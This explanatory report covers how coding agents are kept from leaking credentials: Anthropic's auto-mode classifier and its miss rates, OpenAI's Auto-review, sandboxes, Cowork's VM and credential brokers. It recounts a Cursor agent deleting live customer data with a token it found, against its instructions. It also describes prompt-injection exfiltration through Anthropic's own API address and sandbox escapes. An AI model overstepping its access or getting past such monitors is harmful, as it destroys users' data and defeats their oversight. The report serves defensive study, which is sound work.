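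Even an attentive reviewer needs a sign that something is wrong. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, participants readily identified faulty code when it visibly failed but often missed defects that produced no warning. A leak is more like the silent defect, because the agent can send out a key and still finish the task correctly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that, in the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the researchers could tell if and when users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately and 8% never did. The unnoticed cases typically involved silent credential theft.

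Anthropic later called relying on users to interrupt an agent fallible, because they have to be technical and attentive enough to notice when it goes off track. It expects noticing to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and users run several agents at once. Reading the log afterwards may not help either, because when an attacker has steered an agent into sending data out, the log may show only a successful, authorised request.

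Irreversible actions are rare, which supports letting agents run and also makes it practical to treat those actions differently. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, so the agent can work without asking about each edit. YoloFS still asks before the agent reads a sensitive file. The prompt names the file, so the user doesn't have to work out what a command would open. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before, and users had fewer requests to answer.

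The user could still approve the wrong read, but YoloFS also lets them refuse access to a file once and never be asked about it again. That would suit the many practitioners who say they would never give an agent sensitive data.

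## Claude Code's auto mode, which puts a classifier in the reviewer's place

In Anthropic's tester study, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and redesigned approval screens have only partly helped. Auto mode moves most approval decisions from the user to a permission classifier. Anthropic introduced it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026 as a research preview for business teams.

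Anthropic built auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise turn off approval prompts. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

### One action from request to verdict

In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's work, Claude tried and failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do next.

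Claude Code first compares an action like this with the user's saved rules. A deny rule stops the action, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for a particular test command, normally lets it run. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as permission to run any shell command or any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. These broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

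The built-in tools for reading and searching files run without review. Most edits inside the project do too, and the user can inspect and undo them with git. Publishing a report fits neither group, so the classifier reviews it, along with most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision on whether to block the action, without reasoning and under instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass. If the decision is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. It considers whether a block rule covers the action, whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised the action. It has to judge what a command would do rather than how it is worded, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier should assess the script.

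In March the classifier had more than 20 block rules, including rules against searching stored credentials for a usable token and sending data to a service the user had never named. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the online repositories already linked to it, unless someone adds other destinations. It therefore treats a public code-sharing site as external.

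When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

Anthropic described these limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. The backstop is weaker when no one is there to answer. In March, an unattended run ended when it reached a limit, but now Claude keeps working while the action stays blocked.

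### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the classifier's input.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't sway it toward a bad decision. For example, the agent might wrongly write that the user had already approved a deletion, or that a folder was certainly its own. Anthropic also withholds tool results, such as web pages and files, because an attacker's instructions usually enter through them. If a web page leads the agent to upload a settings file, the classifier sees the upload, which the user did not request, but not the page.

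Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on real cases of overreach when it could read the explanations and results. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

The classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the jobs on a shared cluster, then cancels one by its number. The classifier receives the number but not the list, so it can't determine whether the job belongs to the user or a colleague, or whether the agent made the number up. It can block the action because the user never named that job, but then it will also block some correct cancellations.

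Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts that Claude Code collects itself. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the state of the project's files and sends the result to the classifier. This gives the classifier some of the information it had lacked without letting the agent describe its own action.

The agent still reads tool results, so a separate scanner checks them for signs of prompt injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning before the agent sees the text. An attack has to get past the scanner, mislead the agent and produce an action that the classifier accepts.

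When the main agent gives part of a job to a second agent, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so anything it asks for looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the assignment before the second agent starts. It then checks each action that needs review, and finally the finished work, but a problem found at that last stage only adds a warning to the report.

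### Secrets the classifier may never send out

By August 2026, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier must never approve, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic ranks the classifier's rules in a fixed order. These absolute prohibitions come first, and neither exceptions nor the user's wishes can override them. Ordinary block rules come next, and either an exception or a user message that specifically describes the action can override them.

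In the February exercise, the employee's own message included the upload, but that would make no difference under the August rule. A deceived employee could still leave auto mode and approve the upload, though doing so would take another deliberate step.

The prohibition still depends on a model to identify the actions it covers. By default, the classifier lets Claude read a project's settings file and send each credential to the service it belongs to, because many programs can't work otherwise. The classifier therefore has to determine whether a credential belongs to the service receiving it. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which takes effect before the classifier runs.

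Companies can also remove the protection by accident. If they write their own list of absolute prohibitions without including the marker for Anthropic's defaults, their list replaces those defaults, including the built-in rule against sending data out.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The harmless actions came from its own employees' use of Claude Code. The overreaching actions were also real, taken from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The attempts to send out data were synthetic, and many were disguised.

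| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic exfiltration | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the fast check had caught. Without the slower check, auto mode would be safer but would block about one harmless action in 12.

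If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then at the March rates the classifier would wrongly block about four harmless actions for every 1,000 it reviewed, and would have an 83% chance of stopping the dangerous one. Roughly one block in six would be correct.

Even a low false alarm rate adds up over a session. At a rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure, so it doesn't show that the blocks were justified.

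The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday overreach, but it is also the least certain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 8.2% to 30.3%, so the classifier could be missing anywhere from about one dangerous action in 12 to almost one in three. The 5.7% miss rate on synthetic exfiltration has a narrower interval of about 4.3% to 7.3%.

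The way Anthropic chose and used the 52 cases adds to the uncertainty. Someone had noticed each one, so the set leaves out overreach that people missed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast check and to compare options for what the classifier should see, and a system usually does better on examples that shaped its design than on new ones.

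### When a request sounds like consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

For example, if a user asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), Claude might force-push, which overwrites the version of the code stored online and can destroy a colleague's work. The classifier identifies the force-push as risky but mistakenly allows it because the user asked for a clean-up. It can make the same mistake when the user approved something similar earlier in the session.

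The problem is hard to fix because people rarely list every step they are willing to allow. A classifier that required such a list would block much of the work they want done. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but as of March it had found no change that helped more than it hurt.

A credential can raise the same question. Someone who tells an agent to get a deployment working has not necessarily agreed to let it use an administrator's token it finds along the way.

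The current rules are stricter about consent. To clear an ordinary block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that Claude would overwrite, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. Each approval normally covers only one action. The August announcement gives no new miss rate for real overreach, so it is unclear how much the stricter rules have helped.

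Users can also state limits, such as "don't push", and the classifier enforces them until the user withdraws them. But it rereads the conversation at each check rather than storing the limit as a rule. If the harness summarises the conversation and drops that message, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction, both the classifier and the agent can lose the limit.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved most actions outside the intended limits, but far fewer when the user stated those limits in the request.

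### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Anthropic also brought in two outside companies. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Across all the attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

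Apollo had withheld some attacks, so Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them. On these, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 12% of this set too, the new one would miss about 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work.

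Trajectory Labs compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, using the latest versions as of 17 July 2026. It wrote 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic did not see, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the loss of sensitive data.

| Model | Permission setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
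| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| The same Claude models | Reviews and prompts off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |

These results provide little evidence about whether auto mode is a better reviewer than Auto-review. If each Claude model faced all 720 attempts without a reviewer, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160. The models had resisted nearly every attack, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had far more to stop, and it cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42. Anthropic says the test mainly measures the underlying models, because it left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools.

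The test has other limits. Anthropic commissioned it, and OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The ten runs of each scenario are not independent attacks, so it is safer to count each scenario once. No successes in 72 scenarios is still consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 5% of similar ones. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, but a determined attacker would adapt them to the system in use.

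Evidence from everyday use also favours auto mode, but it is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade their harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had mostly chosen their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The safety systems could also have flagged more minor incidents in auto mode, which would lower auto mode's percentage without making it safer.

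### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more on its sandbox. The agent works inside it without asking for approval, and a reviewer is involved only when an action would cross the boundary, such as contacting a blocked website or changing a file outside the permitted folders. Under Auto-review, that reviewer is a second Codex agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a change of reviewer that gives the main agent no extra access.

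*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720, but auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

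Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer can read tool results and the messages the agent shows the user, though not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. This access may let it find out whose job an agent is about to cancel, but it also exposes the reviewer to any attacker's text in a tool result.

Trębacz and her colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overreach cases and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. When they included attacks that deleted or altered data, the catch rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2%, though they considered many of the extra misses too minor to block. The implied miss rate for overreach, 9.7%, is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but the two are hard to compare because Anthropic used real cases and OpenAI used synthetic ones.

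Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is only an approximate false alarm rate, because some of those users may have approved requests they should have refused.

The companies also treat the user's consent differently. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has given enough authorisation. A user can also ask it to reconsider a denial, and it takes the request into account but can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that type of denial. Anthropic's classifier has a built-in prohibition on sending secrets out, whatever the user says.

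Codex stops its current task after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. OpenAI warns that Auto-review is no guarantee, and its own testers found ways to mislead it. OpenAI's May 2026 documentation still lists the user as the default reviewer, so people had to choose Auto-review.

### Predicting what a user would choose

Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers apply a security policy and look for signs that the user consented. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Yuhao Wu and colleagues instead tried to predict each person's own choices. They asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions about sharing personal data for tasks such as booking travel or filing taxes. For each item, participants could share it always, share it once, refuse once or refuse permanently.

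The model combines a language model, which uses the person's earlier decisions, with collaborative filtering, which uses the choices of people with similar preferences. Without any earlier decisions, its predictions were 66.9% accurate. Answers to one to four earlier queries improved this by 10.8%, and the full system reached the 85.1% reported earlier. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reports that the test covered more than 7,000 decisions.

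Such a model could spare people many routine questions, since most participants were fairly consistent about topics like entertainment. It is less suitable for protecting secrets. When participants wrongly thought a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time, a mistake that an accurate model would copy. They also withheld Social Security numbers in almost half the cases where a task needed them.

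An employee's preferences may not be the right standard for a company's credentials. Brian Sathianathan, chief technology officer of the software company Iterate.ai, told Help Net Security that regulated companies must put compliance rules ahead of learned preferences, even when users would choose otherwise.

### The debate over automated approval

Anthropic's classifier is also a Claude model, Sonnet 5 by default, so it may misread a request in the same way as the agent it is checking. In the March results, the classifier missed a larger share of the actions Claude had really attempted than of the synthetic ones. This is consistent with the two models making the same mistakes, but the two sets also contained different kinds of action, which could explain the gap.

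The usual reply is that the reviewer has a different job. Trębacz and her colleagues point out that an agent trained to finish tasks may treat approval as another obstacle, whereas a separate reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Anthropic's classifier also doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat a mistake in it. These differences should help, but they can't remove errors that come from the model's training. Adding a person may not help much, since Anthropic's testers rarely caught what the classifier missed.

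Critics can also object that the companies selling these agents produced most of the favourable evidence. Anthropic published auto mode's 17% miss rate, although it was unflattering, and let outside companies keep their test cases secret. But Anthropic chose those companies and decided what to publish. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently and found a far higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests than Anthropic had found in its own evaluation.

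Responsibility for a leaked key is harder to settle when a classifier, rather than a person, approved the upload. The company can ask a person what happened, but with a classifier, the user may never have seen the request, and the administrator may just have left the default in place. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their automated reviewers do not guarantee safety.

Yet human approval often provides little accountability. A record that someone clicked "yes" doesn't show that they understood the command, and blaming them won't recover a leaked key. An automated reviewer can leave a better record. Codex, for example, saves its review sessions on the user's computer. A company still has to decide who maintains the list of trusted destinations and who is responsible when the reviewer makes a mistake.

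Willison instead wants to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that less depends on any reviewer.

### Current defaults and production changes

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In current versions, it is the default on every plan in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Users who had already chosen another mode keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Anthropic began extending auto mode to most of its other Claude apps in late October.

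Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in Manual mode. Unattended runs also do, unless someone sets another mode. No one is there to approve actions in an unattended run, so Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the user approved it in advance.

For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. They can do this in auto mode by writing a rule that always requires approval before a certain command runs. The rule matches the command's text, so it can miss the same command written another way. Where that matters, Anthropic suggests a custom check of the full text.

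Asking for approval only before production changes would produce far fewer prompts, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Reviewers therefore need to know what a production change will affect and have time to check it.

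## Claude Cowork, which keeps credentials out of the agent's reach

Reviewing an agent's actions works only if the reviewer, human or automated, recognises the dangerous ones. Isolation limits what the agent can open or contact, even when nobody has noticed anything wrong. Anthropic uses a fairly light form of isolation in Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers, and a stricter one in Claude Cowork, which does office work for people who may never have typed a command.

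### Claude Code's sandbox

Once a developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system restricts every shell command Claude runs and every program those commands start. They can write only inside the project folder and can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic to approved addresses and blocks the rest.

These limits let Claude Code run most commands without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Fewer prompts should help with approval fatigue, but the figure doesn't measure how many leaks the sandbox prevented.

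The file and network limits depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any key it could read. If it could write anywhere, it might regain network access by altering system files.

By default, sandboxed commands can still read most of the computer, including the AWS key file unless the user has blocked that folder. Only the network limit then prevents a command from sending the keys elsewhere, and the user can override it when Claude Code asks whether to allow a connection to a new address. Administrators can instead set Claude Code to block these requests automatically.

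Anthropic documents other exceptions. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Companies can change both settings, but with the defaults, a tired developer sees fewer prompts and can still approve a command that leaks a key.

### A boundary for people who don't read commands

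Anthropic did not expect Cowork's users to judge commands as developers might. Its example is a one-line command that finds and deletes temporary files, which an office worker could hardly be expected to check. Someone who can't read the command can only approve it on trust or refuse work they asked for.

Plain-language prompts would help somewhat, but even with them, participants in Yan's experiment let through about 40% of the overreach, which is far too much when credentials are at stake. Anthropic concluded that when the typical user lacks the expertise to judge an exception, administrators should set an absolute, always-on boundary.

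Cowork's users still decide which folder to share, but this decision is about their own files, and they can make it before the work starts.

The first version of Cowork, released in January 2026, ran in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Cowork mounted two folders from the host, the user's real computer, which made them visible inside the VM. One was the folder the user had selected, and the other held Claude's own settings. Claude could see nothing else on the host.

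The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain. The VM received a separate token with limited rights for that session. Anthropic could make this token revocable, so that cancelling it after a leak would not affect the user's own login.

Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. These options protect files from damage, but Claude can read the folder under all three, so none of them protects a password stored there.

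Originally the agent's main loop ran inside the VM too. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command has to run inside it, and a malicious prompt or a careless click can cause that process to exempt a command. Cowork had no such process, so commands could not be exempted in this way.

This meant that if the VM failed to start, Claude could not respond, even to help the user fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and kept code execution in the VM. It says the effect on security was minimal because the VM still restricts the code that Claude runs.

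That is true for code, but in local sessions the loop also reads and writes files in connected folders, fetches web pages and runs local add-ons directly on the device, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. A permission system in the application controls these actions, so a mistake in that system could expose files that the VM would have kept out of reach. This is of some concern because Anthropic found that established isolation software held up across its products, while the parts it had built itself were more likely to fail.

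Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic explained that people disliked the local VM's effect on disk space, battery and performance, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops (Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*). Each cloud session gets a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. The only tokens it holds are session tokens that expire within hours, while the tokens for connected services such as email stay outside. When Claude needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop app fetches it, but only from folders the user has connected.

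### The leak through Anthropic's own address

Two days after Cowork's release, outside researchers showed that an attacker could get files out of the VM. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison shared on 14 January 2026, describes a user who connects a folder of confidential property records and then adds a document from the internet that contains hidden instructions. Claude follows them and uploads a loan estimate, with financial details and partial Social Security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account.

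Cowork never asked the user to approve the upload. PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it also got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to send out customer records in a separate test. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so we know only that the attack could work.

The VM blocked most of the internet, but Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude. The same address accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account. The attacker's document supplied a key for the attacker's account, and Claude used it. The network filter allowed the request because it was going to Anthropic's address, which was on the filter's list.

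Anthropic had thought of the list as a way to control where data could go. It now treats each entry as granting access to every function at that address. A company that approves GitHub for downloading code, for example, may also allow the kind of public comment that exposed keys in the workflow attacks. To control such leaks, the filter has to check what each request does and whose account it uses.

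Anthropic's repair added a proxy inside the VM that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and accepts only those carrying the token issued to that session. A request with an attacker's key fails, even though it goes to the same address. The check has to happen inside the VM because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer's program.

The weakness was older than Cowork. The researcher Johann Rehberger reported it in Anthropic's chat product on 25 October 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, then acknowledged on 30 October that this had been a mistake. Cowork still launched with the weakness more than ten weeks later. After PromptArmor's disclosure, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it would update the VM, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability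 Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. Anthropic eventually did something close to what Rehberger had suggested, which was to let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

At launch, Anthropic told users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected that this was unfair to people who don't program, and PromptArmor agreed. A user could have expanded the command and looked at the upload, but would have had to know that the key in it belonged to someone else to spot the problem.

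The repair covers only Anthropic's address. Any other approved site may have functions that can carry data out, as Hugging Face's download counts did for Claude Code. Researchers have also found weaknesses in the VM's boundary. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a team reached a Mac's own files from inside the VM, a flaw that Anthropic has partially mitigated. *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (SC Media, 2026) describes a way to remove the network limits on Windows. Anthropic does not consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer.

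### Using a key without seeing it

Publishing code or looking up a customer's order requires a credential. A credential broker, a program outside the agent's environment, lets the agent do such work without giving it the credential. The agent sends its request to the broker, which checks the destination, adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the response.

Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, offers a broker of this kind. The real key stays on the host, and the agent gets only a stand-in value that is useless elsewhere. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy does the same for GitHub. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the proxy also lets the agent push changes only to the branch it is working on and limits its GitHub API requests to the repositories attached to the session. In July 2026, Anthropic was still telling users not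 to put other credentials in these sessions because the sessions had no secrets store. Anthropic has since added "network secrets", which sessions can use without having access to their values.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that an audit of a healthcare company's system found credentials scattered through shell startup files, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The new design moved them into a separate container beside each agent, and the agent sends its requests through a broker. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the broker but can't copy the keys and use them from another computer. The broker also limits the number, size and destinations of requests.

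*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of a commercial vault in which an agent could complete a logged-in request without holding the credential, and the vault sent no credential to unrelated sites. The test covered one configuration in the researchers' own account. The paper lists human approval, narrow permissions and the removal of secrets from responses among the problems that remain. Removing secrets from responses matters because some services return them. For example, if an agent can ask a service to create a new access key, the broker may pass that key back to the agent.

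### When the agent misuses access it was given

A broker stops an agent from revealing a key, but an agent that follows an attacker's instructions can still use the key through the broker. It might delete a database or make a private repository public, and the service would treat the request as authorised.

An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, shows what a broker could and could not prevent. Dodds (2026), in *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents*, recounts that in April 2026 a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential mismatch in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume holding live customer data. The company's founder said this took nine seconds. PocketOS lost about three months of data, which its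 hosting provider, Railway, later restored from separate backups.

No attacker was involved, and the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone had asked for them. If a broker had held the token, the agent would not have found it in a file. However, the token could do anything on the account, although someone had created it only to manage web addresses. If PocketOS had given the agent brokered access with the same rights, the agent could still have deleted the volume without seeing the token. A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had found it.

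Dodds sells a broker called Kody, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but he also points out that the token's rights were too broad. After the incident, Railway changed its service so that customers can recover deleted volumes for 48 hours.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes narrowing access further by giving the agent specific actions instead of general use of a key. For instance, an agent might be able to read an order's status but not issue a refund. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it, so it is not yet clear how well this works. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions each task needs, and a list that is too short will stop legitimate work.

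Limiting a token's lifetime gives a different kind of protection. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), tokens that expire automatically shorten the period in which a leak can do harm. A token that lasts an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an old log a week later. But an attacker who acts quickly, as the thieves in the Dragos study did, can still use it, and might create a new user that outlasts the token. Narrow permissions can prevent the attacker from creating that user, so a token should have both a short life and limited permissions.

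*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's keys, one for each service, in hardware that will not release them. A person would also sign a statement of what the agent may do, and would approve individual actions. The hardware would prevent an agent from copying a key, but the approvals would have the same weaknesses as any other permission prompt.

### One request under four settings

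The table shows where each control, on its own, would act on the February exercise's request to read the AWS key file and send its contents to an outside address.

| Setting | Reading the keys | Sending them out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | Succeeds | Succeeds | The attacker gets the keys |
| Permission prompts | Succeeds without a prompt | Waits for the user's answer | The leak stops only if the user refuses |
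| Network denied | Succeeds | Fails | The attacker gets nothing, but the model provider has received the keys |
| Keys not mounted | Fails | The agent has no keys to send | Neither the attacker nor the provider gets the keys |

With no limits, the only protection is the model's own refusal, which almost never came in the exercise.

Permission prompts depend entirely on the second step. If users refused uploads like this as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, about six in seven would go ahead.

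Blocking network access stops the upload regardless of what the user believes, as long as the user can't approve a new address. Claude Code's sandbox lets them do so by default, so the protection depends on a permission prompt again. An attacker might also find a way to send the keys through an approved address, as happened with Cowork.

If the keys are not mounted, the request fails at the first step because the file does not exist in the agent's environment, even if the network is open and the user approves everything. This protection does not work if the user has left a copy of the keys in the workspace or mounted a folder that contains them. With an open network, the agent could still send out any other file in the workspace. Cowork therefore combines the last two settings, and Anthropic recommends both for Claude Code.

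Neither setting covers an agent that has brokered access to AWS. Instead of stealing the keys, an attacker could ask the agent to copy files from the company's cloud storage into the workspace. The network limit might stop those files from leaving, but only narrower permissions would stop the agent from fetching them.

### What isolation costs

Isolation takes effort to set up. On Linux, developers have to install extra packages before Claude Code's sandbox will run, and some common tools, including Docker, don't work inside it. Developers can run these tools outside the sandbox, but then the sandbox doesn't restrict them. Many other tools need to contact particular addresses, and each address a developer approves is another place credentials could be sent. If the list of approved addresses is too strict, tools stop working, which gives people a reason to loosen it.

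Users also lose some functions. Cowork's cloud sessions can't reach local files, local add-ons or the user's browser unless the desktop app is open and connected, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. Working files that Claude doesn't hand back disappear when the session ends. For Enterprise customers, cloud sessions start with no network access, so an administrator has to allow any outside service a task needs.

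Isolation also doesn't protect secrets inside the workspace folder. The agent has to read that folder to do its job, and people keep passwords in project settings, spreadsheets and notes. Anthropic advised Cowork's users not to share folders containing sensitive information, but PromptArmor points out that Anthropic also encouraged them to have Cowork organise their desktops, where such files often end up. A user can share a folder made for one task, but then has to copy files into it and check what they contain. This is easier than judging shell commands, but it still relies on the user's care.

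Companies lose some ability to monitor what happens inside Cowork's VM. Many install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack, but the isolation that confines Claude to the VM also prevents this software from seeing inside. Administrators can export event logs and read them afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. An intrusion inside the VM could therefore go unnoticed for longer than one on the host.

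Moving Cowork to the cloud does not solve this, because cloud sessions run entirely outside the company's computers, and Anthropic's servers process any local file Claude opens. Companies that build their own agents have had another option since November 2026, when Anthropic released a self-hosted version of its Managed Agents service. *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that customers can run the harness and sandboxes themselves and keep the credentials and session history on their own systems. They then also have to maintain the isolation, including the network rules that Anthropic got wrong in Cowork's first release.
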